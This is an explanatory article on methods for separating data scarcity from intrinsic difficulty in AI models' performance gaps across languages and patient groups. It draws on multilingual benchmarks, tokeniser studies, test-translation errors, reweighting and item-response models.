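# Separating data scarcity from intrinsic difficulty when a model performs worse on some groups

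## Two explanations for the same performance gap

AI models often make more errors on some groups of inputs than on others. The groups may be languages, dialects, patient populations or kinds of photograph, and the difference in measured error between two groups is called a performance gap. One common explanation is data scarcity, which means the model had too little usable training data from the group and would do better with more. Another is intrinsic difficulty, which means the group's inputs are harder to learn or predict, so a gap would remain even with equal amounts of data. The two are hard to tell apart because groups with little data usually differ from groups with plenty in other ways.

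Such gaps persist in the models of 2026. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged 93.0 on translation sequences through high-resource languages (those with abundant text) and 79.4 through low-resource ones. *M-GATE* (2026) followed translation scores across successive model releases and found that the gap is shrinking, with the low-resource average rising from 0.33 to 0.51 and the high-resource average from 0.82 to 0.85. That trend does not identify a cause, because newer models differ from older ones in data, size and design all at once.

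### The case of Telugu

Telugu, a southern Indian language with tens of millions of speakers, illustrates the problem. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same logic puzzles in English and six other languages. In one puzzle, the model had to rank the players in a tournament from a list of match results, and adding matches made it harder. With few matches, accuracy was close to 100% in every language. As the lists grew, accuracy fell sooner in Telugu than in English, and Gemini 3 Flash scored up to 35 percentage points lower in Telugu. Bad translation is unlikely to explain the gap. Native speakers had checked the templates, and when the researchers translated the templates of the worst-performing languages back into English, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on the original English puzzles.

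Telugu has little text on the web. English is used on 49.7% of the websites whose language is known to W3Techs (2026), a survey of web technology, while Telugu is used on less than 0.1% (W3Techs, *Usage of Telugu as content language broken down by operating systems*, 2026). Telugu also has its own script and builds long words by adding suffixes to a stem. Any of these features could produce the gap, alone or together. Jain and colleagues suggest that low representation in the training data might explain why Tamil and Telugu had the largest gaps overall, but they leave open whether the way models split up text contributes. Their sample also cannot isolate the effect of script, because all six languages they compared with English use non-Latin scripts.

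Comparing more languages does only a little to separate the two explanations. Script alone explains the gaps poorly. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the strongest model listed scores 96.7% for Hindi, which has a non-Latin script, and 78.9% for Yoruba, which has a Latin one. Scarcity alone is also a poor explanation. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools, found the largest drops in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, even though Chinese and Japanese have a great deal of text. The drops came partly from agents mishandling variant forms of names when calling tools. In *DeepSEA* (2026), which covers Southeast Asia, question answering and summarisation scores were lowest in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, which all have little data and non-Latin scripts. Scores also dropped sharply in Ilocano, which has little data but a Latin script. *DeepSEA* names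 scarcity and script together as obstacles, and scores of this kind can do little more to separate them.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, analysed this for predictions about people, such as whether a patient in intensive care will die. If the model has too few records from a group, collecting more should help. If the model is of a kind that cannot fit the group's pattern, the developer has to change the model. If the hospital never measured something that strongly affects survival in one group, more records of the same sort would leave that group's outcomes just as hard to predict, and only a new measurement could help. Chen and colleagues prove that if the unpredictable part of the outcome differs between groups, no model can equalise their expected errors unless the developer adds new information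 or accepts predictions that are worse than the best possible.

### Loss, tokens and perplexity

A loss measures how wrong one prediction is. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to lower its average loss on a collection of examples, called the training data. Researchers check how the model does on new inputs with a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. The model's error is its average loss on the test set. When answers are simply right or wrong, the error can be the share of wrong answers.

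A language model also needs a tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens that the model predicts one after another. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. Most tokenisers keep frequent strings of characters whole and break up rare ones, so a word from a language that is rare in the text used to build the tokeniser tends to be split into many short pieces.

Perplexity is the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 64 corresponds to a choice among 64 equally likely tokens. Averaging per token makes perplexity hard to compare between languages, because the result depends on how many tokens the tokeniser cuts the text into. Suppose a model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 2^60. If the tokeniser cuts the sentence into 10 tokens, the average loss is 6 bits per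 token and the perplexity is 2^6, or 64. If it cuts the sentence into 20 tokens, the average loss is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8, even though the model has predicted the sentence equally well.

### The question as a counterfactual

Let group A be English and group B be Telugu, and let L_g(n) be the error on group g after training on n examples from that group, with the learning method, the tokeniser and the rest of the training set held fixed. The group's learning curve plots L_g(n) against n. If the developers used n_A English examples and n_B Telugu examples, the observed gap is L_B(n_B) − L_A(n_A), which compares the languages at different amounts of data.

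The useful question is what the error on Telugu would have been if the model had had as much Telugu as English. That error is L_B(n_A). Subtracting it and adding it back splits the gap in two:

L_B(n_B) − L_A(n_A) = [L_B(n_B) − L_B(n_A)] + [L_B(n_A) − L_A(n_A)]

The bracket with only Telugu errors is the part of the gap due to scarcity, which is how much extra Telugu data would reduce the error. The bracket comparing Telugu with English at n_A examples each is the equal-data gap. This split is arithmetic, so it holds whatever causes the gap, but calculating the two parts requires estimating the learning curve.

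L_B(n_A) is normally not observed. There is less Telugu text than English text, so nobody can train the model needed to measure it. Each method for separating scarcity from difficulty either estimates this missing number or finds a stand-in for it. Researchers extend a learning curve beyond the data they have, retrain a model after adding or removing data, compare languages that happen to have similar resources, or construct artificial languages whose quantities they can set.

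An easy stand-in is to discard English data until only n_B examples remain, then compare L_B(n_B) with L_A(n_B). This measures the equal-data gap at the smaller amount, which may differ from the gap at n_A because one language's curve may fall faster than the other's, or the curves may cross.

An equal-data gap at any finite amount of data differs from the limiting gap, which is the difference in error that would remain with unlimited data for both groups. A model might need ten times as much text in Telugu as in English to reach a given error but still reach it eventually, in which case the equal-data gap would be real and the limiting gap would be zero. Two groups could also have similar errors after a thousand examples but level off at different errors after a billion. "Harder to learn" can therefore mean that the model learns more slowly or that its error stays higher permanently, and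 evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The limiting gap is harder to estimate because, as Chen and colleagues note, the final level of a learning curve is hard to determine from samples of practical size.

Even the amounts n_A and n_B are often uncertain. They depend on the unit, because the same content can take more bytes in one language than in another. Outsiders also have to rely on what developers disclose. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a grammar test in many languages, calls developers' reporting of how much training data is in each language subpar. It mentions Apertus as an exception, a family of models whose developers report that roughly 40% of the pretraining data is not English.

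### Difficulty for which learner?

If a model trained on equal amounts of data still did worse on Telugu, the remaining gap could be intrinsic, or it could be a design effect, meaning that it comes from a choice such as the tokeniser, the text encoding or the number of languages that share one model's capacity. For example, a tokeniser fitted mainly to English can break Telugu words into fragments that carry little meaning. More Telugu data might partly make up for this, but the cause is the tokeniser rather than a shortage of data or a property of Telugu.

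Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and concluded that gaps between languages rarely reflect intrinsic difficulty. In their account, poor tokenisation and encoding lengthen text without adding meaning, unrelated languages interfere with each other inside a shared model, and texts with equal token counts contain unequal amounts of content. Gaps often shrink when researchers correct for these problems, but do not necessarily disappear. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from pretrained models and standard test sets, which may underrepresent the languages with the least data.

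The word "intrinsic" needs care because difficulty always depends on how the input is represented and on what is learning from it. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) illustrates this with encryption. If a model labels sentences as positive or negative, encrypting the sentences makes the task much harder for the same kind of model. By Shannon's standard measure, however, the sentences still contain exactly as much information about the labels, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that translation into a language with a very complex grammar could have a similar effect.

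They measure difficulty relative to a family of models V, using a quantity that earlier researchers had defined:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that models in the family V can approach when they predict the label Y without the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can approach with it. The difference is the information in X that the family can use to predict Y, and the dataset is difficult for the family when this value is low. A better representation of the input, such as the decrypted text, can raise the value even though it adds no information in Shannon's sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

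Scarcity remains a problem for both ideas. Researchers estimate I_V by training models on a finite dataset, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the estimate may be inaccurate when that dataset is small. A low estimate for a group with little data could therefore reflect the shortage of data.

The puzzles of Jain and colleagues show that difficulty can depend on the learner. On a task of finding the shortest chain of friends between two people, Gemini 3 Flash scored up to 12 points lower in Chinese than in English, while GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 25 points higher in Chinese. Chinese is therefore not the harder language for every model on this task. But the two models differ in both training data and design, so we can't tell from the reversal which of these mattered.

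In practice, whether a gap counts as intrinsic difficulty or a design effect depends on which alternatives researchers have tried. If the gap closes when they change the tokeniser and keep the data the same, it was a design effect. It is fair to call a gap intrinsic if it persists across every reasonable tokeniser, encoding and architecture, although an untried design could still close it. Part of the remaining gap may be irreducible error, which even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs.

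### Confounders, mediators and selection

Most evidence about real groups comes from comparing cases that nobody assigned at random, and three problems recur in it.

A confounder is a factor that affects both the amount of data and performance. Standard spelling is a plausible example. It makes a language easier to publish in, so more text exists, and it also makes each word easier to predict. Languages with more text would then have lower error even if the extra text did nothing, so a simple correlation would overstate the benefit of collecting data.

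A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Long words may lead a tokeniser to cut text into more pieces, which may in turn worsen the model's predictions. A researcher who compares only languages with equal numbers of pieces per word will find little effect of word length, because the comparison removes the route by which word length acts. Shani and colleagues describe the link between complex word forms and poor performance in roughly these terms. Long words may still matter a good deal under existing tokenisers, even if they would hardly matter under a better one.

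Selection concerns which groups are included in the comparison. If a benchmark included a language only when its makers could find enough text and translators, its low-resource languages would be the better-documented ones, and scarcity would look less harmful than it is. Sometimes the sample is too small to support any general statement. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers about images, the low-resource category consists of one language, Kazakh, so a result for that category could be due to scarcity or to anything else particular to Kazakh.

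### What counts as too little data

Data can also be scarce when a group has plenty of text but little of it is usable. Developers clean web text with automatic rules, such as discarding pages whose word counts fall outside set limits. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a dataset covering more than 2,000 languages, documents that average word counts vary too much between languages for fixed limits to work equally well. A rule that suits English may discard good pages in a language with long words and few words per page. Usable text may also lack variety. A million sentences of scripture and government notices would teach a model little about how people ask a doctor for advice. The n in a learning curve is therefore informative only to the extent that additional examples would resemble the existing ones.

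Data scarcity can also differ between stages of training. Language models are first pretrained to predict very large amounts of general text, much of it from the web. Common Crawl, which publishes one of the main archives of web pages, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. Developers then train the model further on smaller collections, such as example instructions with good answers or text in a particular language. A language can have enough text for pretraining but almost no examples for the later stage. A model might then predict the language well but follow instructions in it badly, and developers would need to collect more example instructions rather than more web pages.

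Developers' lists of supported languages are a poor guide to either stage, as results for Tatar, a Turkic language of Russia, show. *TatBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models prefer grammatical Tatar sentences to ungrammatical ones. Qwen3-32B, whose developers list Tatar as supported, was right 81.1% of the time. Gemma-4-31B, whose developers do not, was right 92.4% of the time, probably because of its scale and the Tatar text that happened to be in its pretraining data. Models that researchers had trained from scratch on Tatar or adapted to it did better still, with near-perfect scores on most constructions, including some on which the large general models scored close to chance. Models can therefore learn Tatar grammar from the text that exists. But scarcity may not be the only reason the general models do worse, since a model built for Tatar can also have a tokeniser that suits Tatar and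 does not have to share its capacity with a hundred other languages.

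## Checking that the test is equally hard for every group

A performance gap can also come from the test. A model's error rates in English and Telugu are averages over two sets of questions. If the Telugu questions are harder, or their answer key contains more mistakes, the model will score lower in Telugu however well it has learned the language, and collecting more Telugu text will not help. Researchers therefore need to check the questions, the answers that count as correct, and the mix of easy and hard cases in each group before looking for a cause in the training data.

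### Errors in translation, scoring and labels

Translating one set of questions into every language may not make a test equally hard in each. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a popular test for which professional translators put 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages. On the original version, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Data scarcity is unlikely to explain the lower French score, since French has far more text than Telugu and GPT-5 scored 92.4% in Telugu.

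Some of the translations were wrong. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but in the German version the discount applies to each additional glass, which changes the answer. There were also scoring errors, because the scoring program expected numbers in English format. It misread French answers that used a dot to separate thousands, and it marked down answers in Bengali digits. The table shows some of the gaps between English and other languages, in percentage points, before and after the corrections.

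| Model and language | Original test | Scoring corrected | Scoring and questions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |

Errors in the test account for nearly all of GPT-5's gap in French, but for little of the gap in Swahili for GPT OSS 20B, a much smaller model. The Swahili gap could still come from data scarcity, intrinsic difficulty, or both.

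The corrected test may understate the gaps of strong models. They score close to 100% in every language, which leaves little room for a gap, and the ranking puzzles of Jain and colleagues showed a Telugu gap only when the lists of matches were long. The repairs may also have removed some real difficulty. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong in translation, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and checked that models could solve the new versions. If a question was already translated correctly but models found it hard in Telugu, the new translation could have made its wording easier. The scoring correction does not have this weakness, and it removed 10 points of GPT-5's French gap by itself.

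Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, avoided selecting questions by failure. They took machine translations of English tests into EU languages and had four language models mark the translation errors, whether or not the models under test had answered correctly. They then fitted this equation to the answers of eight models:

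Pr(correct in translation) = σ(β_T·T + β_S·S + β_EN·y_EN + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains a marked error, S is 1 if the English original was already flawed, and y_EN is 1 if the same model solved the English version. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ converts the sum into a probability. A translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of the translated cases, so the overall loss was roughly 0.63 × 6.8, or 4.3 points.

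This is a correlation, and intricate questions may be both harder to translate and harder to answer in a second language. Adjusting for whether the model solved the English version only partly corrects for that. GPT-5.2, which marked the translation errors, also agreed only moderately with professional translators about where they were. When Thellmann and colleagues predicted what the models would score without translation errors, the ranking hardly changed. A translated test can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much worse each one does in other languages.

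Translation can make a question easier too. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) documents cases where translating a question separately from its answer options revealed the correct option through grammatical gender.

Mistakes in the answer key, or label noise, have a predictable effect. Suppose the answers are yes or no, the model is wrong with probability e, and the key is wrong with probability q, independently of the model. The measured error is then

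e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

If the model is wrong 10% of the time on both groups, but the answer key is wrong 1% of the time for one group and 10% for the other, the measured errors are 10.8% and 18%. The gap of about 7 points comes entirely from errors in the key. This could easily happen in medicine if one group's diagnoses came from hurried clinics and the other's from specialists.

### Questions written separately for each language

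Even a perfect translation of an English test contains the questions that English speakers thought worth asking. The alternative is to write new questions in each language, but they may not be equally hard across languages.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compares the two approaches in 31 languages. For each language, native speakers wrote 500 questions about locally relevant topics from popular Wikipedia pages, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the other questions into English. Eleven models, the newest from around the start of 2025, answered the questions. The main results cover the half of the questions based on the more visited pages.

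GPT-4o's score in a language differed by up to 22 points between the local questions and the translated English ones. It scored higher on the local questions in some languages and on the translated ones in others, so the difference nearly cancelled out when averaged over all languages. The ranking of the models also stayed the same. But a developer would draw different conclusions about which languages need more work depending on which questions they used.

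Tagalog had the second-highest average score on the local questions, above many languages with far more text. Hupkes and Bogoychev guess that the Tagalog question writers wrote easier questions. Scores on the English translations offer some support for this. If Tagalog scored well because the models were unusually good at Tagalog, its advantage should shrink when the same questions are asked in English. But only Russian fell by more than five places in the English ranking, so Tagalog stayed near the top.

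Bengali moved the other way, from 26th place to 4th. Its questions can't have been especially hard, so the problem is more likely the models' command of Bengali, but the comparison doesn't show whether too little Bengali text is the cause. The comparison is imperfect because models often recall local facts better in the local language. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 6 points higher on average when it answered questions in their original language than in English. Russian's fall from 7th to 21st could therefore mean its questions were hard, or that the models had learned the relevant facts mainly from Russian text.

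Quality checks can also be uneven. Hupkes and Bogoychev acknowledge that they were less likely to notice mistakes in languages they do not understand. They discovered that their program did not strip punctuation from Urdu answers only late, after some scores looked suspiciously low.

### The same errors in a different mix

Two groups can have different error rates even if the model does equally well on comparable cases from each. Suppose a hospital model is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard cases, whichever group the patient belongs to.

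| | Share of easy cases | Share of hard cases | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% |

Reweighting shows that the difference in mix produces the whole gap. Giving group A the same mix as group B means counting each of its easy cases 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times and each of its hard cases 0.6/0.2 = 3 times. Group A's error then becomes 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, the same as group B's. If the model had been wrong on 40% of group B's hard cases, group B's error would have been 26%, and a gap of 6 points would have remained after reweighting.

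### What to hold equal

In practice, researchers don't have a list of easy and hard cases, so they have to choose a variable to reweight by. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains how the right choice depends on why the groups differ. It considers a model that uses inputs X, such as a patient's age and test results, to predict whether an outcome Y happens. A is the patient's group, and R is the model's score, its estimate of the probability that Y happens.

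Even the best possible predictor, whose score is the true probability of the outcome given the inputs, usually has different error rates in different groups. For patients with a 2% risk of dying, it predicts survival and is wrong 2% of the time. For patients with a 45% risk, it still predicts survival but is wrong 45% of the time. A group with more patients near 50% will therefore have a higher error rate, although no model could do better with the same inputs.

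Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect, to describe how groups can differ. In two of the four basic graphs the inputs cause the outcome, as when smoking causes disease, and in the other two the outcome causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. The last column gives the variable that explains the gap if the model does not use group membership as an input.

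| Setting | Causal direction | What differs between groups | What is the same | Hold equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X → Y | How common each input is | Risk for a given input | X |
| Outcome shift | X → Y | Risk for a given input | How common each input is | Neither X nor Y works |
| Label shift | Y → X | How common the outcome is | Inputs for a given outcome | Y |
| Presentation shift | Y → X | Inputs for a given outcome | How common the outcome is | Neither X nor Y works |

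Under covariate shift, one group might be older on average, but people of the same age and health have the same risk in both groups. Under outcome shift, people with identical records have different risks because of something the records omit, such as air pollution. Under label shift, a disease causes the same symptoms in both groups but is more common in one. Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms in each. Real groups may differ in several of these ways at once, and then holding X or Y equal does not work either.

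Holding the score R equal explains the gap in every setting, but only if the model is the best possible for each group separately. A score of 30% from such a model means a 30% chance in every group, so any gap comes from how many people in each group receive each score. The last column also changes if the model takes group membership as an input. Holding Y equal then no longer explains the gap under label shift, and holding X equal explains it under covariate shift only if the model is the best possible.

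The test itself generalises the hospital example. Let V be the variable to hold equal and m_i the error on case i. For each group a, the researcher takes the whole population and weights each case by the probability that someone with its value of V belongs to the group:

w_i ∝ P(A = a | V_i), M_a = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i, T_a = (average error in group a) − M_a

M_a is the error the population would have if V were distributed as it is in the group. If T_a is close to zero, differences in V can account for the group's higher or lower error. The probabilities in the weights are unknown, so Pfohl and colleagues train a second model to estimate them.

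They tried this on Californian census records divided by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained a good part of the gaps when the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it was to predict who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding each person's group to the inputs also improved predictions for nearly every group. The relationship between inputs and outcome therefore seems to differ between groups in that task, as in outcome shift.

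### Why reweighting cannot rule out scarcity

A gap that disappears after reweighting may still come from too little data. In the hospital example, the model might get 30% of hard cases wrong only because it saw few of them in training, and with enough examples it might get only 10% wrong. Group A's error would then fall from 10% to 6% and group B's from 20% to 8%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 2, so scarcity would account for 8 points of the original gap. The original reweighting still closed the gap completely, because the model was equally bad at hard cases from both groups.

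Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership passes the test that holds X equal, however badly it fits the data. A poor model can also pass the test that holds R equal, because its scores can still mean the same thing in every group. They leave to future work the problem of separating errors due to limited data from errors that even the best predictor would make.

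When the groups' inputs hardly overlap, holding X equal also seems to explain every gap, whatever the true cause, because each input belongs to only one group and has no match in the others. Languages are an extreme case, since no Telugu sentence is also an English one. Researchers have to match on something more abstract, such as the meaning of the question, so they use translated tests and, for comparing language models, parallel text.

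Selection bias, where some cases are more likely than others to enter the dataset, can invalidate these checks. If inclusion depends only on the inputs or the group, the best model for each group still gives correct probabilities for the full population, although its average error may change. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the probabilities become wrong, but a given score still means the same thing in every group. If inclusion depends on the outcome together with the inputs or the group, the same score may mean different things in different groups.

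One of the paper's simulations has this last kind of selection. The dataset includes 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Someone whose true risk is 50% would then appear to have a risk of 38% in the first group (0.5/1.3) and 24% in the second (0.25/1.05). A model that learned these figures would look accurate for both groups on test data from the same source, but in the full population it would underestimate risk for both, and by more for the second. Reweighting the recorded cases can't reveal this unless the researcher knows how people got into the dataset.

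### Comparing groups one question at a time

Psychometrics, the study of measuring knowledge and mental abilities, has a long-established method for finding questions that are unusually hard for one group. Researchers match people by their total score, then compare how often each group answers a particular question correctly. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from different groups with about the same knowledge and skill perform substantially differently on it. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how the American testing organisation ETS uses this method.

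A flagged question is not necessarily unfair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer in a licensing exam for nurses. Women may find it easier than men with the same total score, but the question is fair if every nurse should know the answer. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which analysed 42,180 school test questions in the United States, found that many of the words linked to such differences came from topics the tests deliberately covered.

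Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method to about 100 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups here are languages, and the same models take the test in each one. Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P(correct) = σ(θ_i − b_j)

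where θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the question's difficulty. They estimated difficulties separately for each language. To put two languages on the same scale, they lined up the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages, and then checked how far each remaining question had shifted relative to English. On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of these questions had shifted significantly, and the figure was 63% for both Telugu and Swahili. On Global MMLU, a translated test of general knowledge, the average was 31.8%. For the flagged questions, a typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points.

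Some of the shifts probably come from mistranslations like those Peter and colleagues found in MGSM. Others could come from data scarcity, for instance if a model's training data contained too little Telugu text about gardening for it to follow a problem about a lemon tree.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability belongs to particular questions rather than to a language as a whole. But their method could not have detected a difficulty shared by every question in a language, because lining up the scales removes it. The algebra of the Rasch model makes the reason clear:

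σ((θ − c) − b) = σ(θ − (b + c))

On the left, a model has c less ability in Telugu, while on the right, every Telugu question is harder by c. The predicted answers are the same in both cases, so no pattern of right and wrong answers on the test can distinguish them.

Humphry and Montuoro (2021), in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, make the same point about human examinations. The Rasch model estimates a person's ability from the total score, and the predicted results on all the questions have to add up to that total. A group therefore cannot do worse than predicted on every question. If the whole test is biased against a group, the bias appears as lower estimated ability. They suggest estimating ability from a broad test and then checking parts of it separately. In their reasoning test for Australian students, boys did better on the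 non-verbal half and girls on the verbal half, and the whole-test estimates concealed much of this. Checking the parts can expose a bias in one half relative to the other, but not a bias common to both.

### What human scores can add

People's scores on the same questions provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model. If Telugu speakers did as well on the Telugu version of a test as similar English speakers did on the English version, then missing information, bad translation or a faulty answer key would be unlikely to explain a large gap between a model's scores on the two versions. If the Telugu speakers did worse, the test might be at fault, or they might have had less schooling in the subject.

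Finding similar groups of people is hard. PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds, is translated and carefully prepared, yet *Inference on Generalized Latent Variable Models with High-Dimensional Responses and Covariates* (2026) found PISA questions that functioned differently depending on the test language or country, most often in reading. Giving both language versions of a test to bilingual people would help, although many bilinguals read one language better than the other.

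Human checks can also be too weak to establish equal difficulty. *MultiLoKo* had two people other than its writer answer each question, and discarded the question if either thought the original answer was wrong or found the question ambiguous. This removes many flawed questions but doesn't test how hard they are, so it would not have prevented the Tagalog set from being easier.

A language model's difficulty ratings are a poor substitute for testing people. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), language models predicted how hard questions from a large reading and writing test had been for the people who took it. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached an agreement score of 0.578, where 1 is perfect. All the models had trouble identifying the hard questions, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

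Equal human scores would still not show that two languages are equally hard for a model. A person reading Telugu sees whole words and has had years of practice with the language, while a language model may receive the words as dozens of fragments. Similarly, if doctors predict survival poorly from one group's records, the records may lack something important, but a model might also find a pattern the doctors missed. The doctors' error rate is therefore only an upper limit on the irreducible error.

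## Correlating performance with the amount of training data

The commonest evidence that data scarcity causes performance gaps is a scatter plot. Researchers plot each language's test score against the amount of training text it has, then fit a line. Because the amounts range from thousands of words to billions, they usually take logarithms:

score = a + b · log10(n)

Here n is the amount of text, and b is the number of points associated with a tenfold increase in text. Each language contributes only one data point from its own learning curve, so the line runs through many different curves. It correctly predicts how a model would do in Telugu with as much text as English only if Telugu would then do as well as the languages that already have that much.

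Many studies report Spearman's rank correlation instead of a slope. It compares how the languages rank by amount of training data with how they rank by score. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. A rank correlation doesn't show how many points the score would rise with more data.

### Two studies of web text and test scores

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each question has an English sentence, such as "The doctor believes the treatment works", a version with a changed meaning, such as one where the doctor doesn't believe it, and a translation of the original. The model is right if it places the translation closer to the original than to the changed version, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

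They compared the average score in each language with the amount of text the language has in CC-100, a collection of web text. The Spearman correlation was 0.766 on one set of translations and 0.733 on another. CC-100 is a reasonable measure of training data for the five models built on XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on it, but only a rough one for the others.

*BLiMPPI* tests models' grammar on words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative. "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, while "She drinks milk anymore" is not. It correlates the accuracy of 12 multilingual models across 33 languages with each language's share of Common Crawl. Accuracy rose significantly with that share for the Aya, Llama and Qwen families, but not for Gemma and Apertus, whose developers put more emphasis on covering many languages.

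For the largest Gemma model, the missing correlation could be a ceiling effect, because it scored at least 93.6% in every language and its scores therefore varied little. A ceiling effect can't explain the missing correlation for the smallest Gemma, whose scores ranged from 68.1% to 100%. A more plausible explanation is that its training mix differs from the web's, although Google has not published the mix.

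### Languages with more text have other advantages

Many languages with a lot of text are related to English or share its script, so a model can reuse some of what it learned from English. Their tests may also be better, and faulty tests lower scores, as the translation errors in MGSM did. These confounders can make a line much steeper than the true effect of data. Consider four invented languages:

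| Language | Words of text | Related to English | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million | No | 62% |
| Q | 10 million | No | 64% |
| R | 100 million | Yes | 80% |
| S | 1 billion | Yes | 82% |

The best-fitting line through all four languages rises by 7.6 points for each tenfold increase in text. But within both the group related to English and the unrelated group, ten times as much text adds only 2 points. The rest of the slope comes from the related languages' 14-point advantage. A developer who collected ten times as much text in language P would therefore gain less than 7.6 points.

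Comparing languages within the same family and script removes this problem, but only if some of them have a lot of text and others have little. If every language in a family has about the same amount, the comparison can't show how performance changes with the amount of text, and the regression has to rely on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line.

### Tokeniser quality is partly a result of scarcity

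Tokeniser quality looks like another confounder. Michail and colleagues found that scores were lower for languages whose text the XLM-RoBERTa tokeniser cuts into more pieces, with correlations between −0.516 and −0.786 on their three test sets. A researcher might therefore add tokens per word to the regression to separate the effect of data from that of the tokeniser.

But tokens per word also mediates the effect of data on accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025), which relates tokens per word to accuracy in African languages, acknowledges that data scarcity tends to raise the number of tokens per word. Suppose ten times as much text adds 3 points of accuracy directly and another 4 by producing a better tokeniser. The total effect is 7 points, but a regression that holds tokens per word fixed would attribute only 3 to data.

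Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, measured how much tokeniser quality depends on data. They trained tokenisers on mixtures of English and Nepali, raising the Nepali share from 5% to 95%, and used two versions of the rule that first splits text into words. A common version treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classifies Nepali vowel signs as marks, not letters, so this version breaks a word at every vowel sign, and no later step can rejoin the pieces.

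Over the whole range, the number of tokens per Nepali word changed by 1.7% with the letters-only rule and by 33.9% with a corrected rule. When Nepali made up half the text, the letters-only tokeniser used 4.78 tokens per word and the corrected one used 1.58. Tokeniser quality therefore depends considerably on data under the corrected rule, but almost entirely on design under the common letters-only rule.

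Adjusting for tokens per word can also introduce bias, because different causes can produce the same number. Llama-3's tokeniser has a letters-only rule and uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word. DeepSeek-V3's tokeniser accepts vowel signs but still uses 4.29, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Nepali script in its training text. Holding tokens per word fixed across languages would tend to match a language that has plenty of text but a badly handled script with one that has little text but a well-handled script. If the badly handled script also causes problems elsewhere in the model, the benefit of data will look smaller than it is.

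### Web share as a stand-in for training data

When developers don't disclose the makeup of their training data, researchers use an observable proxy, such as a language's share of web text. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had to reason this way in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, where they asked GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write in two West African languages, Hausa (about 80 million speakers) and Fongbe (about 2 million). A language-identification program recognised all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa texts as Hausa, but only 53% of its Fongbe texts as Fongbe.

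Adjovi and colleagues think training data is the likely cause, because international broadcasters publish in Hausa, while Fongbe has little presence on the web. They acknowledge that they can't test this, since neither OpenAI nor Google discloses the mix of languages in its training data. With only two languages, the effect of the amount of text also can't be separated from the effects of other differences between them. For instance, Fongbe writing has to mark tone, and the identification program may be less reliable for Fongbe.

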